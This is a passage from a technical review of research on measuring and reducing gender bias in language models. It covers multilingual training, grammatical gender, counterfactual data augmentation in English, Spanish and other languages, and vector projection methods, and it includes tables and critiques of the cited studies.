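Nie, Fromm and colleagues ran the most direct test of how language mix affects bias in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024). They trained five models on one language each (English, German, French, Italian or Spanish) and a sixth on all five. Every model had the same design and processed 52 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. The single-language models have 2.6 billion parameters each, and the multilingual one has 2.8 billion because it needs a larger vocabulary.

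The researchers translated two English tests by machine and had people check a sample. For CrowS-Pairs, the table shows the percentage of gender-related sentence pairs where the model preferred the stereotype, minus 50, so zero means no preference. It also shows the percentage of correct answers on Belebele, a reading test with four choices per question.

| Language | Gender bias, one language | Gender bias, five languages | Reading, one language | Reading, five languages |
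|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.1 | −3.8 | 31.7% | 27.0% |
| German | 10.6 | 3.8 | 35.3% | 27.8% |
| French | 10.9 | 2.2 | 35.1% | 30.0% |
| Italian | 7.2 | −2.2 | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| Spanish | 6.2 | −0.3 | 35.2% | 27.8% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that multilingual training effectively reduces bias, and the multilingual model's bias scores are indeed closer to zero in every language. But the model may score near zero because it is choosing almost at random. On the reading test, it did only slightly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Random choices on roughly 300 gender pairs would usually give a bias score within 6 points of zero, and all five of the model's scores fall in that range.

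The likely reason is that the multilingual model processed only 10.4 billion tokens in each language, a fifth of what each single-language model processed, although the total amount of text was equal. Its lower scores could come from the mix of languages, from weaker ability in each one, or from both. Nie and colleagues attribute the reading results to the smaller amount of text per language.

The second test, BBQ, offers three answers per question, so guessing would give 33 percent. On gender, all the models answered between 23.6 and 26.9 percent correctly, whether they were trained on one language or five. They almost never chose "unknown", even when it was correct, and on the clear questions they picked the right person about half the time. Across all topics, accuracy was about 34 percent with multilingual training, up from about 27 percent without it, but that is roughly chance. The BBQ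 results therefore provide almost no evidence that multilingual training reduces gender bias.

Training two more models would settle much of this. An English model trained on 10.4 billion tokens would have as little English text as the multilingual model, and a multilingual model trained on 260 billion tokens would have as much text in each language as the single-language models. The second case is closer to what developers in small languages face, because they have so little text that in practice they would add other languages to it rather than replace four fifths of it.

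*Double Trouble* (2026) shows how to run such an experiment, although it does not measure bias. It compares 40 English-only and bilingual models with 310 million parameters, first with equal amounts of English and then with equal total training. It also checks whether the differences exceed those between models trained on the same language from different random starting points. Adding a second language changed where English concepts fell on scales such as red to white, so it could also change where "nurse" falls between "man" and "woman". Whether that would weaken or strengthen the stereotype is unknown.

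Comparisons of existing models have not settled the question either. *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?* (Öztürk, Nedelchev and colleagues, 2023) found the strongest bias in English single-language models and the weakest in Turkish ones, while a multilingual version of GPT-2 partly contradicted the stereotypes. Gamboa and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their survey that multilingual models show the same social biases as English models. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) audited three multilingual models that match images with text and found stronger gender bias in each than in its English-only baseline.

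### Grammar and gender equality

*On the Relationship of Social Gender Equality and Grammatical Gender* (Biesialska, Solans and colleagues, 2024) examines whether bias in models is related to a language's grammar or to gender equality in the country where people speak it. The researchers tested 17 gap-filling models in English, German, Spanish and Polish. Job titles would have revealed the person's gender in three of these languages, so they used sectors of the economy instead, as in "She works in the construction sector". They calculated how much naming the sector changed the probability of words for women and men, using the same logarithmic ratio that Bartl and colleagues had used for jobs.

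Polish models had the lowest stereotyping scores, followed by Spanish ones. German and English models had similar average scores. Biesialska and colleagues suggest that Polish models may be less biased because Polish also marks gender on verbs.

| Language | Models | Of these, large versions | Test sentences that reveal gender elsewhere | Gender equality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.780 |
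| German | 3 | 0 | 1 of 5 | 0.801 |
| Spanish | 5 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 0.788 |
| Polish | 3 | 0 | 3 of 5 | 0.709 |

The Polish result may have a simpler explanation. In three of the five Polish sentences, a verb or pronoun shows whether the person is a woman or a man (fourth column). The model can then infer the hidden word from the grammar, whether or not it sees the name of the sector, so the score stays near zero. Grammar would lower the measured bias without changing what the model has learned about women and work.

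The effects of size and language are also hard to separate, because the large versions were generally more biased and only English and Spanish had them. Without the large versions, the English models moved closer to zero on average than the German and Spanish ones. The amount of training text ranged from about a billion tokens for one Polish model to 235 billion for a Spanish one, and one of the three German models started out as an English model.

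A second measure subtracts the difference between women and men in the country's workforce from the stereotyping score. Biesialska and colleagues call the result representation bias, although it does not measure how often a text mentions women. The nearly linear relation they report between the two measures follows from the formula, which subtracts the same amount for every model in a language. This amount, averaged over the three sectors, is about −0.02 for Poland and −0.24 for Spain and the United Kingdom. A model with no stereotypes would therefore seem almost perfectly representative in Polish and quite biased in English.

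Even without these problems, four languages could not support a general claim. Only English lacks grammatical gender, so anything else that sets English apart could explain a difference between it and the other three. The comparison with gender equality has only four data points, one per country, so the countries' order on the index would exactly match or exactly reverse the models' order by chance one time in twelve. Testing more models in the same four languages would not help. Poland has the lowest equality score but the least biased models, so the results do not suggest that less equal countries have more biased models.

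Pairing each language with one country is also questionable. *From Language to Country to Valence* used locally written Reddit posts and found that models showed more bias in Mexican contexts than in Spanish ones, and more in Australian than in Canadian ones. Spanish had the highest gender bias of four languages, but French and German also have grammatical gender, so grammar alone cannot explain why Spanish ranked highest.

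Studies that test one model in many languages hold size and design constant. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) had GPT-5 mini, a large commercial model, respond in 15 languages besides English. The instructions stayed in English, so translated instructions could not distort the comparison. Even with 15 languages, a study could miss a correlation below about 0.5 between bias and gender equality.

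Ouyang and colleagues measured how much the adjectives in small models' bedtime stories about girls differed from those in stories about boys. With Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was larger in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which do not. With Qwen 3 8B, it was about the same in both groups. If grammatical gender by itself pushed models toward different descriptions, both models should have shown the effect. EuroGEST found stereotypes in languages with and without grammatical gender, so a model does not need gendered endings to learn them.

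## Reducing bias by changing the training text

Training moves a model toward the proportions in its corpus, so one way to reduce bias is to change those proportions by adding, removing or rewriting sentences. The best-known method is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each gendered sentence with the gender reversed. This is simple in English, but in languages like Spanish, swapping a single word often makes the sentence ungrammatical because other words must agree with it in gender.

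### Swapping words in English

A program searches the corpus for words from a list of gendered pairs, such as *he* and *she* or *actor* and *actress*. When it finds "The doctor went to his home", it adds "The doctor went to her home". *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) explains that Lu and colleagues, who developed the method, did not copy sentences in which the gendered word refers to someone mentioned by name. Otherwise, the program would copy a sentence about Marie Curie and her Nobel Prizes and change "her" to "his".

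Suppose again that "The engineer said that" comes before "he" 80 times and before "she" 20 times. The copies add 20 uses of "he" and 80 of "she", so each pronoun now follows the phrase 100 times. The training loss is then lowest when the model gives both pronouns the same probability.

In principle, the gender-swapped copies remove stereotyping bias as well as representation bias. If a text mentions five male doctors and five female nurses, the copies add five female doctors and five male nurses, so the text no longer ties either job to a gender.

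Tokpo and Calders (2023) point out in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* that swapping gendered words using a list misses every word that is not on the list and can produce ungrammatical sentences. Even English has ambiguous cases, since *her* becomes *his* in "her car" but *him* in "I saw her".

The copies can also make a model less fluent, because some of them are unlike anything people write. To address this, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, swap the words and then have Llama 3 8B rephrase each copy and add context. They then estimate how uncertain the model they want to correct, which is smaller, is about the meaning of each rewritten sentence, and discard the most uncertain ones, for example the top 30 percent. They report less bias than with plain swapping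 and no loss of language ability in five English models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

### Changing a whole Spanish sentence

Spanish articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun, so swapping the noun alone produces an error:

| Version | "The German engineer is very skilled" |
|---|---|
| Original | El ingeniero alemán es muy experto. |
| Only the noun swapped | El ingeniera alemán es muy experto. |
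| Whole sentence changed | La ingeniera alemana es muy experta. |

Four of the six words have to change. Hebrew verbs also show gender, so a set of rules written for Spanish would not work there. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a method that learns which words have to agree. It has four steps:

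1. A program analyzes the sentence. It finds each word's part of speech, dictionary form and grammatical tags, and which words depend on which.
2. It changes the tag of one noun for a person, here *ingeniero*, from masculine to feminine.
3. A statistical model works out which other tags have to change.
4. Another program produces the new word forms. From *experto* and the tag "feminine singular", it makes *experta*.

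The third step is the new part. The model gives each possible combination of tags, m, a probability

Pr(m) ∝ Π φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

where the product covers all pairs of words that the grammar links. The factor ψ is high if the tags of two linked words fit together. The model learns it from sentences that linguists have analyzed, 14,187 in Spanish and 5,241 in Hebrew. The factor φ discourages unnecessary changes. It equals a number α, greater than 1, if a word keeps its old tag, and 1 if the tag changes.

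After the noun becomes feminine, the adjective *alemán* can stay masculine or become feminine. Suppose ψ is 20 when an adjective agrees with its noun and 1 when it does not, and α is 2.7, about the value the researchers chose. Keeping the masculine tag scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7, and switching to the feminine scores 1 × 20 = 20, so the feminine form gets a probability of 20/22.7, or 88 percent. If α were 50, the adjective would stay masculine and the sentence would be ungrammatical.

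Native speakers changed 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand so that the researchers could check the results. The table compares the method with a few fixed rules, such as making adjectives agree with nouns. The comparison excludes the noun that the program deliberately changed.

| Language and method | Changes that were correct | Needed changes found | F-score | Correct word forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
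| Spanish, fixed rules | 97.0% | 51.5% | 67.2% | 86.3% |
| Spanish, learned | 92.7% | 74.0% | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| Hebrew, fixed rules | 89.0% | 40.1% | 55.3% | 83.6% |
| Hebrew, learned | 87.1% | 62.4% | 72.7% | 86.8% |

The last column overstates how well the method works, because most words don't need to change and count as correct if the program leaves them alone. The method missed about a quarter of the needed changes in Spanish. If such misses were independent, a sentence with three other words to change, like the one about the German engineer, would be entirely correct only about 40 percent of the time. But the test sentences averaged 37 words, much longer than this example, and short sentences are probably easier.

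Some errors occur because the method doesn't identify which nouns refer to the same person. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), it may change the engineer to a woman and leave the writer a man. It also cannot distinguish between *alemán* meaning a German man and *alemán* meaning the German language.

### Effects on Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian models

Zmigrod and colleagues then tested whether the copies reduce bias. For each of four languages, they took a million Wikipedia sentences and trained three small models: one on the original text, one on text with copies that swap only the noun, and one on text with fully changed copies. The models were recurrent, an older design than that of today's language models. The table shows the log-likelihoods that the Spanish models gave to three phrases meaning "the good engineer".

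| Phrase | Original text | Only the noun swapped | Whole sentence changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| El ingeniero bueno | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| La ingeniera buena | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| El ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

Fully changed copies shrank the log-likelihood gap between the male and female engineer phrases from 3.7 to 2.0. If these are natural logarithms, the male phrase went from about 40 times as likely as the female one to about 7 times. Swapping only the noun left the gap at 3.8 (the paper prints 6.2, which doesn't match its own log-likelihoods) and made the ungrammatical phrase the most likely of the three.

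Across all nouns and four adjectives, the full method reduced the gap by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. It preserved grammar better than simple swapping in every language except Hebrew, where it had made more mistakes.

This gap mixes the two kinds of bias, since a model that prefers masculine forms for every job would also have a large gap. The researchers separated Spanish nouns that appear mostly in the masculine from those that appear mostly in the feminine. The preference shrank in both groups, which is better evidence that the copies weakened stereotypes. The test covers only short phrases built from the same nouns the program had changed, so it doesn't show whether the models would write about more female engineers.

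The method also treats masculine generics as if they referred to men. *Los ingenieros son expertos* ("the engineers are skilled") may describe a mixed group, but its feminine copy, *Las ingenieras son expertas*, can only describe women. The resulting text may therefore describe more women than men, even though it balances masculine and feminine word forms.

### Later attempts in other languages

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Microsoft researchers Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) reused the method to correct systems that translate from English. They found that it rarely changed articles in French and Italian and often left the job title unchanged. They replaced parts of the method with dictionaries and handwritten rules, such as one that contracts *de el* to *del* in Spanish. They also restricted it to short sentences with one job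 title and one gendered pronoun.

The researchers gave the systems a small amount of further training on balanced sentence pairs, from 413 in Spanish to 1,041 in Italian. The test sentences make clear whether the person is a woman or a man, and the table shows how often the translation used the correct gender.

| Language | Fits the stereotype, before | After | Contradicts it, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
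| Spanish | 69.9% | 92.3% | 52.0% | 75.4% |
| French | 71.9% | 86.0% | 41.4% | 64.0% |
| Italian | 51.8% | 64.8% | 34.9% | 56.6% |

Accuracy rose in every language, with almost no loss of translation quality. But the systems still did better when the gender fitted the stereotype. In Spanish, this gap shrank only from 18 to 17 percentage points, even though the training text used each job title equally often in both genders and in matching sentences. The gap shrank more in French and Italian. Training on a set of 388 handcrafted sentences, such as "The logistician finished her work", raised overall accuracy by about the same amount in Spanish and Italian and by more in French, but slightly lowered translation quality.

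In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, Galea and Borg (2025) used plain word swapping on Maltese text. They translated an English list into 193 word pairs and applied it to 411,000 sentences, about 17 percent of which contained a word to swap. Maltese also has gender agreement, and 25.5 percent of the 200 swapped copies they checked contained grammatical errors. There were too many copies to correct by hand.

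Galea and Borg continued training two gap-filling models, BERTu and mBERTu, on the original sentences and the copies together. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 percent means no preference for stereotypes, BERTu's score fell from 55.4 to 49.2 and mBERTu's from 51.2 to 48.8. They consider this the most effective of the four methods they tried.

The swapped words may not account for the whole drop. Another of the four methods used the same sentences without the copies and randomly switched off more of the model's connections during training. It lowered BERTu's score to 53.9 and mBERTu's to 50.2. Ordinary training on the unchanged sentences would show how much the copies contributed. The Maltese test also covers biases other than gender, and Galea and Borg did not check whether the faulty sentences had made the models worse at Maltese.

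Machine translation can avoid the agreement problem. In *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023) swapped words in 20,000 English Wikipedia sentences related to India and translated the results into Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi. They then continued training two multilingual gap-filling models. The bias score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how often the models' predictions depend on whether a sentence contains a woman's or a man's name.

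| Text used for further training | XLM-R | IndicBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| English only | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The tested language only | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| The tested language and English | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The scores are averages over the six languages. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that related languages help one another. They may be right, but the last row also involves six times as much text as the second and third, which alone could explain the improvement. Even the best scores are far from zero.

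Translation can also bring back the bias. Naik and colleagues translated swapped English sentences and got worse results than with re-inflection. They suspect that the translation system, which has the same gender bias, changed some of the sentences back.

Reducing bias in one language can increase it in another. In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), training a multilingual version of BERT on gender-swapped German text lowered its bias score in German from 9.3 to 6.4 but raised it in English from 6.1 to 10.2. Gender-swapped French and Dutch text also raised the English score. Developers of a multilingual model would therefore have to retest every language after each correction.

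### Further training on stories about men or women

Derner and colleagues had GPT-4o write new stories in Spanish, Valencian and English instead of swapping words. Some stories were only about men and others only about women. From these they made three sets of 5,000 sentences per language: male-only, female-only and balanced. They then continued pretraining three small models on each set for fewer than 20 steps (parameter updates), which is very little training.

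The researchers tested the models with ten story openings, such as "A story in a hair salon tells that" and "A story during a parliamentary session tells that". Each model continued each opening for about 100 tokens, and the researchers repeated this five times. They counted masculine and feminine words for people using the same method as on Spanish and Valencian corpora. The table shows the average ratios of male to female references.

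| Model | Language | Before | Male-only | Balanced | Female-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Valencian | 3.21 : 1 | 6.63 : 1 | 2.82 : 1 | 0.98 : 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Valencian | 3.47 : 1 | 4.52 : 1 | 2.06 : 1 | 1.09 : 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Valencian | 3.77 : 1 | 5.90 : 1 | 2.04 : 1 | 1.10 : 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Spanish | 3.38 : 1 | 3.89 : 1 | 2.08 : 1 | 1.14 : 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Spanish | 2.81 : 1 | 3.77 : 1 | 1.90 : 1 | 1.14 : 1 |
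| Llama 3.2 3B | Spanish | 3.03 : 1 | 4.65 : 1 | 1.95 : 1 | 1.06 : 1 |

The English ratios, which came from a simple word search, moved in the same directions. This is strong evidence that the training text causes representation bias. All three sets were the same size and came from the same source, so the difference between male-only and female-only text must come from the people in the stories.

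Balanced text left the models well short of balance, while female-only text almost achieved it, probably because training moved the models only part of the way toward the new text. Before training, about 22 percent of Qwen's Valencian words for people were feminine. Balanced text, with 50 percent, raised this to 33 percent, and female-only text, with about 99 percent, raised it to 48 percent. Both times, the model moved roughly a third of the way toward its new training text. The other models behaved similarly in Spanish and Valencian, except that balanced text hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B in Valencian.

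If this explanation is right, the near-perfect ratios after female-only training depend on when the researchers stopped training. More steps would probably have produced stories mostly about women. The stories would also have been more alike, since Derner and colleagues found that the output became noticeably less varied when they trained for much longer. A developer who uses one-sided text to reduce bias has to measure the output repeatedly and stop when it is balanced.

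Each run also has only ten stories, so a few characters can shift the ratio. For Llama 3.1 8B in Valencian, the drop from 3.21 to 2.82 after training on balanced text could be due to chance, because it is smaller than the standard deviation between runs before that training (0.51). The rise to 6.63 after male-only text and the changes after female-only text are far too large to be due to chance in the same way. But the five runs repeat only the writing, not the training, so we don't know how much the ratios would vary if the researchers trained the same model again with the sentences in a different order.

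### Whether equal counts remove stereotypes

Derner and colleagues measured only how often the stories refer to women and men. Their ten openings include a management meeting, a parliament and a research laboratory, but also a hair salon, a primary school and a wedding. If a model wrote only about men in the five stereotypically male settings and only about women in the other five, its ratio could be close to 1:1 even though every story followed a stereotype. They don't report ratios for individual openings, although these would be easy to calculate from the same stories.

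One-sided text could even strengthen some stereotypes. Stories only about women have women in every role, which might weaken the link between leadership and men. But if GPT-4o described its female characters as warmer and its male characters as more ambitious, as small models did in bedtime stories, the models would learn these descriptions from the further training. The balanced set would have the same problem, because it combines the two kinds of stories.

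Counterfactual copies are better suited to removing stereotypes because they put women and men in the same sentences. However, the Spanish translation results show that a few hundred balanced sentences can raise accuracy for everyone while leaving the advantage of stereotyped sentences almost intact. They may be too few to outweigh the 77 million sentence pairs on which the Spanish system was first trained. Researchers have to train a model from scratch to see what a fully balanced corpus does.

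### Retraining small English models from scratch

Training even a BERT-style model from scratch takes more than 500 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). Trhlik and colleagues reduced this to about 30 by training a BabyLM on its much smaller corpus. This let them train the same English model on several versions of its corpus and run controls.

The first experiment added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus 59 percent larger. The control run added the same number of randomly chosen sentences, unchanged. All models trained for the same number of steps, so those with a larger corpus went through it fewer times.

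The swapped copies clearly reduced bias. The model learned some aspects of English more slowly at first but nearly caught up. The control model lost as much ability, but its bias fell only slightly, so the loss of ability explains only a small part of the reduction. Three more training runs with different random starting points gave much the same result.

In the second experiment, automatic classifiers labeled 3.4 percent of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Trhlik and colleagues either deleted these sentences or had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite them politely while keeping their meaning.

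| Change to the corpus | Effect on bias | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped copies added | clear reduction | slower at first, then almost the same |
| Control: random sentences duplicated | small reduction | same loss as with swapped copies |
| Toxic sentences deleted | clear reduction | slight loss |
| Control: as many other sentences deleted | smaller reduction than without toxic text | same slight loss |
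| Toxic sentences rewritten | small reduction | slight gain |
| Women, men and ethnic groups varied at random | larger reduction than with swapped copies | slight gain |

Deleting toxic text worked better than rewriting it. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have added its own style and biases when rewriting the text. Rewriting may also make a sentence polite without removing its stereotype, especially when the instructions are to keep the meaning.

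For the last experiment, the researchers used a model that other researchers had trained to rewrite demographic references. It processed the corpus in pieces of 128 tokens and randomly changed a person's gender or ethnicity. In one example, a girl called Catherine became a boy called Cameron, with matching pronouns. The model altered 85 percent of the pieces, nearly always by changing gender, and the new characters were women, men and non-binary people in similar proportions. It replaced text instead of adding copies, so the corpus didn't grow. This may be one reason the language model trained on it did not lose ability.

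The bias score behind these results covers ethnicity and other topics as well as gender. Many of the deleted sentences contained racist or sexual insults, so deleting them may have reduced racial bias more than gender bias. FinGPT's developers also filtered out obscenity and personal attacks, but the English result is not good evidence that this made their model less likely to portray physicians as men.

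It is also uncertain how well a BabyLM stands in for a larger model. Trhlik and colleagues applied several existing remedies to both BERT and their BabyLM, and found that the effects on the two models had a correlation of 0.98. But their method looks for the combination of scores with the highest correlation, and with so few remedies to compare, it would produce a high figure even if the models were only loosely related. They recommend using BabyLMs to find promising remedies, which developers should then test on larger models. Both models fill in missing words, so the comparison provides little evidence about models that write text.

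### Obstacles in other languages

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments in another language, and research on remedies outside English is scarce. Gamboa and colleagues found that 74 of the 106 papers in their survey measured bias without trying to reduce it. They think one reason is that many remedies require datasets that are hard to find in languages other than English. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) states that no research had focused on reducing bias in languages with few resources, but this overlooks the work on Punjabi and Gujarati.

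The first obstacle is measurement. The BabyLM experiments relied on English tests of both bias and ability, and Trhlik and colleagues note that versions in other languages exist but are very limited. A team working on Valencian would need both kinds of test.

Few small languages have the resources needed to build tools that rewrite training text. The re-inflection method needs thousands of grammatically analysed sentences, a list of nouns for people and a program that produces word forms. The English program that changes mentions of women, men and ethnic groups learned from a large collection of examples that people had rewritten by hand.

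Large commercial models may make these tools unnecessary. GPT-4o wrote whole stories in Valencian for Derner and colleagues, so a current model can probably change the gender in a Spanish or Valencian sentence without making agreement mistakes. But processing a whole corpus this way would be expensive, since even Aitana's small corpus has more than a billion tokens. The rewritten text might also contain the larger model's own stereotypes, as may have happened with the toxic sentences.

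The third obstacle is the shortage of text. Deleting 3 percent of an English corpus is harmless because developers can replace it with other text. FinGPT's developers had no spare Finnish text and were already repeating what they had. Adding copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped doesn't shrink the corpus, but the copies are almost identical to the originals, so they add little new Finnish.

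A program could swap first names and words like *nainen* ("woman") and *mies* ("man") in Finnish text without breaking the grammar, because Finnish words don't have to agree in gender. It would have fewer words to swap than in Spanish, but they would include the first names that follow job titles, which is where FinGPT's bias was measured.

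## Reducing bias after pretraining

Few groups that use a small model can afford to retrain it from scratch on a corrected corpus, but they can alter the finished model's internal vectors, train it a little further or change the instructions it receives. Researchers developed most of these methods for English, and they usually judge success by the probabilities a model assigns to prepared sentences, not by the text it writes.

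### Removing a gender direction

A language model turns each sentence into vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Projection methods find a direction in these vectors that separates sentences about women from sentences about men, then remove it. Eleven of the 106 papers in Gamboa and colleagues' survey used this approach.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, introduced a version called Sent-Debias, which has four steps:

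1. List pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as *man* and *woman*.
2. Find real sentences that contain these words, for example in Wikipedia and film reviews, and copy each one with the other word of the pair.
3. Compute a vector for every sentence and find the main direction in which the two versions differ.
4. Subtract the part of any new sentence's vector that lies along this direction.

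If v is the gender direction, scaled to a length of 1, and h is the vector of a sentence, the corrected vector is

ĥ = h − (h · v) v

where h · v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the model gave "The boy is coding" the vector (5, 4) and "The girl is coding" the vector (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). If "I am an engineer" has the vector (2, 4), its position along v is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4. Subtracting 4 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (−1.2, 1.6). The table shows the same calculation for four jobs.

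| Job in the sentence | Original vector | Position along v | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | (2, 4) | 4 | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| Mechanic | (1, 2) | 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Nurse | (1, −3) | −1 | (1.8, −2.4) |
| Receptionist | (−1, −2) | −2 | (0.6, −0.8) |

After the correction, all four sentences are at zero along v. But the second number is still positive for the two mostly male jobs and negative for the two mostly female ones, so a program could tell the groups apart.

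Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) addresses this by repeating the removal. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier, a program that separates two groups with a straight boundary, to distinguish male from female vectors. They remove the direction it used, train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until classifiers do no better than guessing. If the first round in the example removed v, the second would remove the remaining difference, and all four vectors would become (0, 0). Real vectors have far more directions, so most of their content survives.

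The researchers tested INLP on English vectors for the words most strongly associated with men or women. Before the procedure, a linear classifier identified the gender association of every test word correctly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, about chance level. Learning the directions from data also worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten directions based on pairs such as *she* and *he* reduced it only to 80.7 percent.

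### What projection leaves behind

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argues that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings mostly hide it. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so the stereotype remains in the distances between supposedly neutral words.

Gonen and Goldberg tested two methods older than Sent-Debias and INLP, including the word-vector projection method that Sent-Debias extends. They took the 1,000 words that were most biased before correction and had a program sort the corrected vectors into two groups by similarity alone. With the projection method, the groups matched the words' original gender associations for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected words also predicted the original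 associations of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy. They warn that a program that ranks job applicants could learn from these remaining associations.

Some of this surviving information isn't stereotypical. The words most associated with women included "breastfeeding", and "nurse" and "caregiver" would be close in meaning even if half of all nurses were men. So although the experiments show that a zero score along one direction is poor evidence that a model has no bias, they don't show how much harmful bias remains.

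INLP passes only some of these tests. The type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg used fell to chance accuracy, but a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still identified the original gender association 85 percent of the time. The correlation between a job's original bias and the bias of its neighboring words also fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

Hidden information matters less if the program using the vectors cannot extract it. Ravfogel and colleagues used a linear classifier to predict people's professions from BERT vectors of 393,423 English biographies. The classifier identified professions correctly at different rates for women and men, and INLP cut the typical gap from 0.184 to 0.095. Overall accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. This reduced bias in a practical task, but the task did not involve generating text.

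Later work on word vectors suggests that projection removes some forms of bias but leaves others. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and disturbed other relations between words less. According to the paper, INLP is also unlikely to remove subtler forms of bias. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that repeated projection shrinks the vectors, and proposes using neural networks instead of linear classifiers to find what to remove. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) found that removing one direction from three common sets of word vectors eliminated most of the bias along that direction, but associations between groups of words persisted.

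Grammatical gender also causes problems for the older projection method, which failed on Italian and German word vectors in research cited by Bartl and colleagues. Nouns of the same grammatical gender appear with the same articles and adjective endings, so their vectors are similar whether they refer to people or tables. A direction computed from these vectors mixes grammar with ideas about women and men. Removing that direction could also cause grammatical errors, because a Spanish model needs the gender of *la profesora* to produce *cansada* ("tired") later in the sentence.

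### Projection and other remedies in whole models

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods on English models, including the standard BERT and the smallest GPT-2, each with little more than 100 million parameters. Two of the methods continue training on Wikipedia, one with gender-swapped text and the other with extra dropout, which randomly switches off more of the model's connections during training. Webster and colleagues, who proposed dropout as a remedy, suspected that it keeps a model from learning unwanted associations between words.

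The fifth method, Self-Debias, leaves the model unchanged. It first gives the model a sentence such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender." It then lowers the probability, in the actual text, of words that this sentence makes more likely.

The table shows how often the models preferred a stereotyped word to its opposite in sentences about gender. A score of 50 percent means no preference.

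| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Gender-swapped text | 59.6% | 64.0% |
| Extra dropout | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| INLP | 57.3% | 60.2% |
| Sent-Debias | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Self-Debias | 59.3% | 60.8% |

Projection lowered these scores the most, but Meade and colleagues consider Self-Debias the strongest method because it also worked more consistently for race and religion. Better bias scores often came with a loss of language ability, which made it hard to tell whether a method had removed bias or just weakened the model. For example, in a model that writes text, the last vectors determine the next word, so removing gender from them may also remove what the model needs to continue "My mother said that" with "she".

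Trhlik and colleagues compared a similar set of methods on three English gap-filling models: BERT and two BabyLMs. They added a debiasing loss, which changes what the training procedure minimizes. In simplified form, it is

L = L(task) + λ · L(stereotype) + μ · L(change)

The task is to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The second term penalizes stereotyped associations, and the third penalizes changes to parameters that matter for what the model has already learned. The numbers λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties.

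| Method | Effect on bias | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Sent-Debias | reduction in all three models | varied by model |
| INLP | reduction in all three models | gain in one BabyLM, loss in the other, no severe loss in BERT |
| Gender-swapped copies added | reduction | loss |
| Gender swapped without keeping the original | reduction | modest loss |
| Debiasing loss | largest reduction among the training methods | largest loss |
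| Extra dropout | weaker reduction | less consistent across models |

The INLP row refers to the version that removes gender. A version that removed race didn't lower the overall bias score and made the models less accurate.

The debiasing loss appears to reduce bias the most, but it also damages the model's ability the most, even though one of its terms is meant to prevent this. Part of the drop in the bias score may therefore reflect lost ability. Trhlik and colleagues report no controls that would separate this from a real reduction in bias, unlike in their experiments with the pretraining corpus. The bias score again covers topics besides gender.

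The evidence that dropout reduces gender bias is weak. In Meade and colleagues' tests, dropout slightly raised the gender scores of both BERT and GPT-2, and in Galea and Borg's Maltese experiments it lowered the bias scores only a little.

Bartl and colleagues trained the English BERT further on 4,454 short, gender-swapped Wikipedia passages, then repeated their test with job titles. A positive score means naming the job makes a word for a woman or man more likely.

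| Jobs | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
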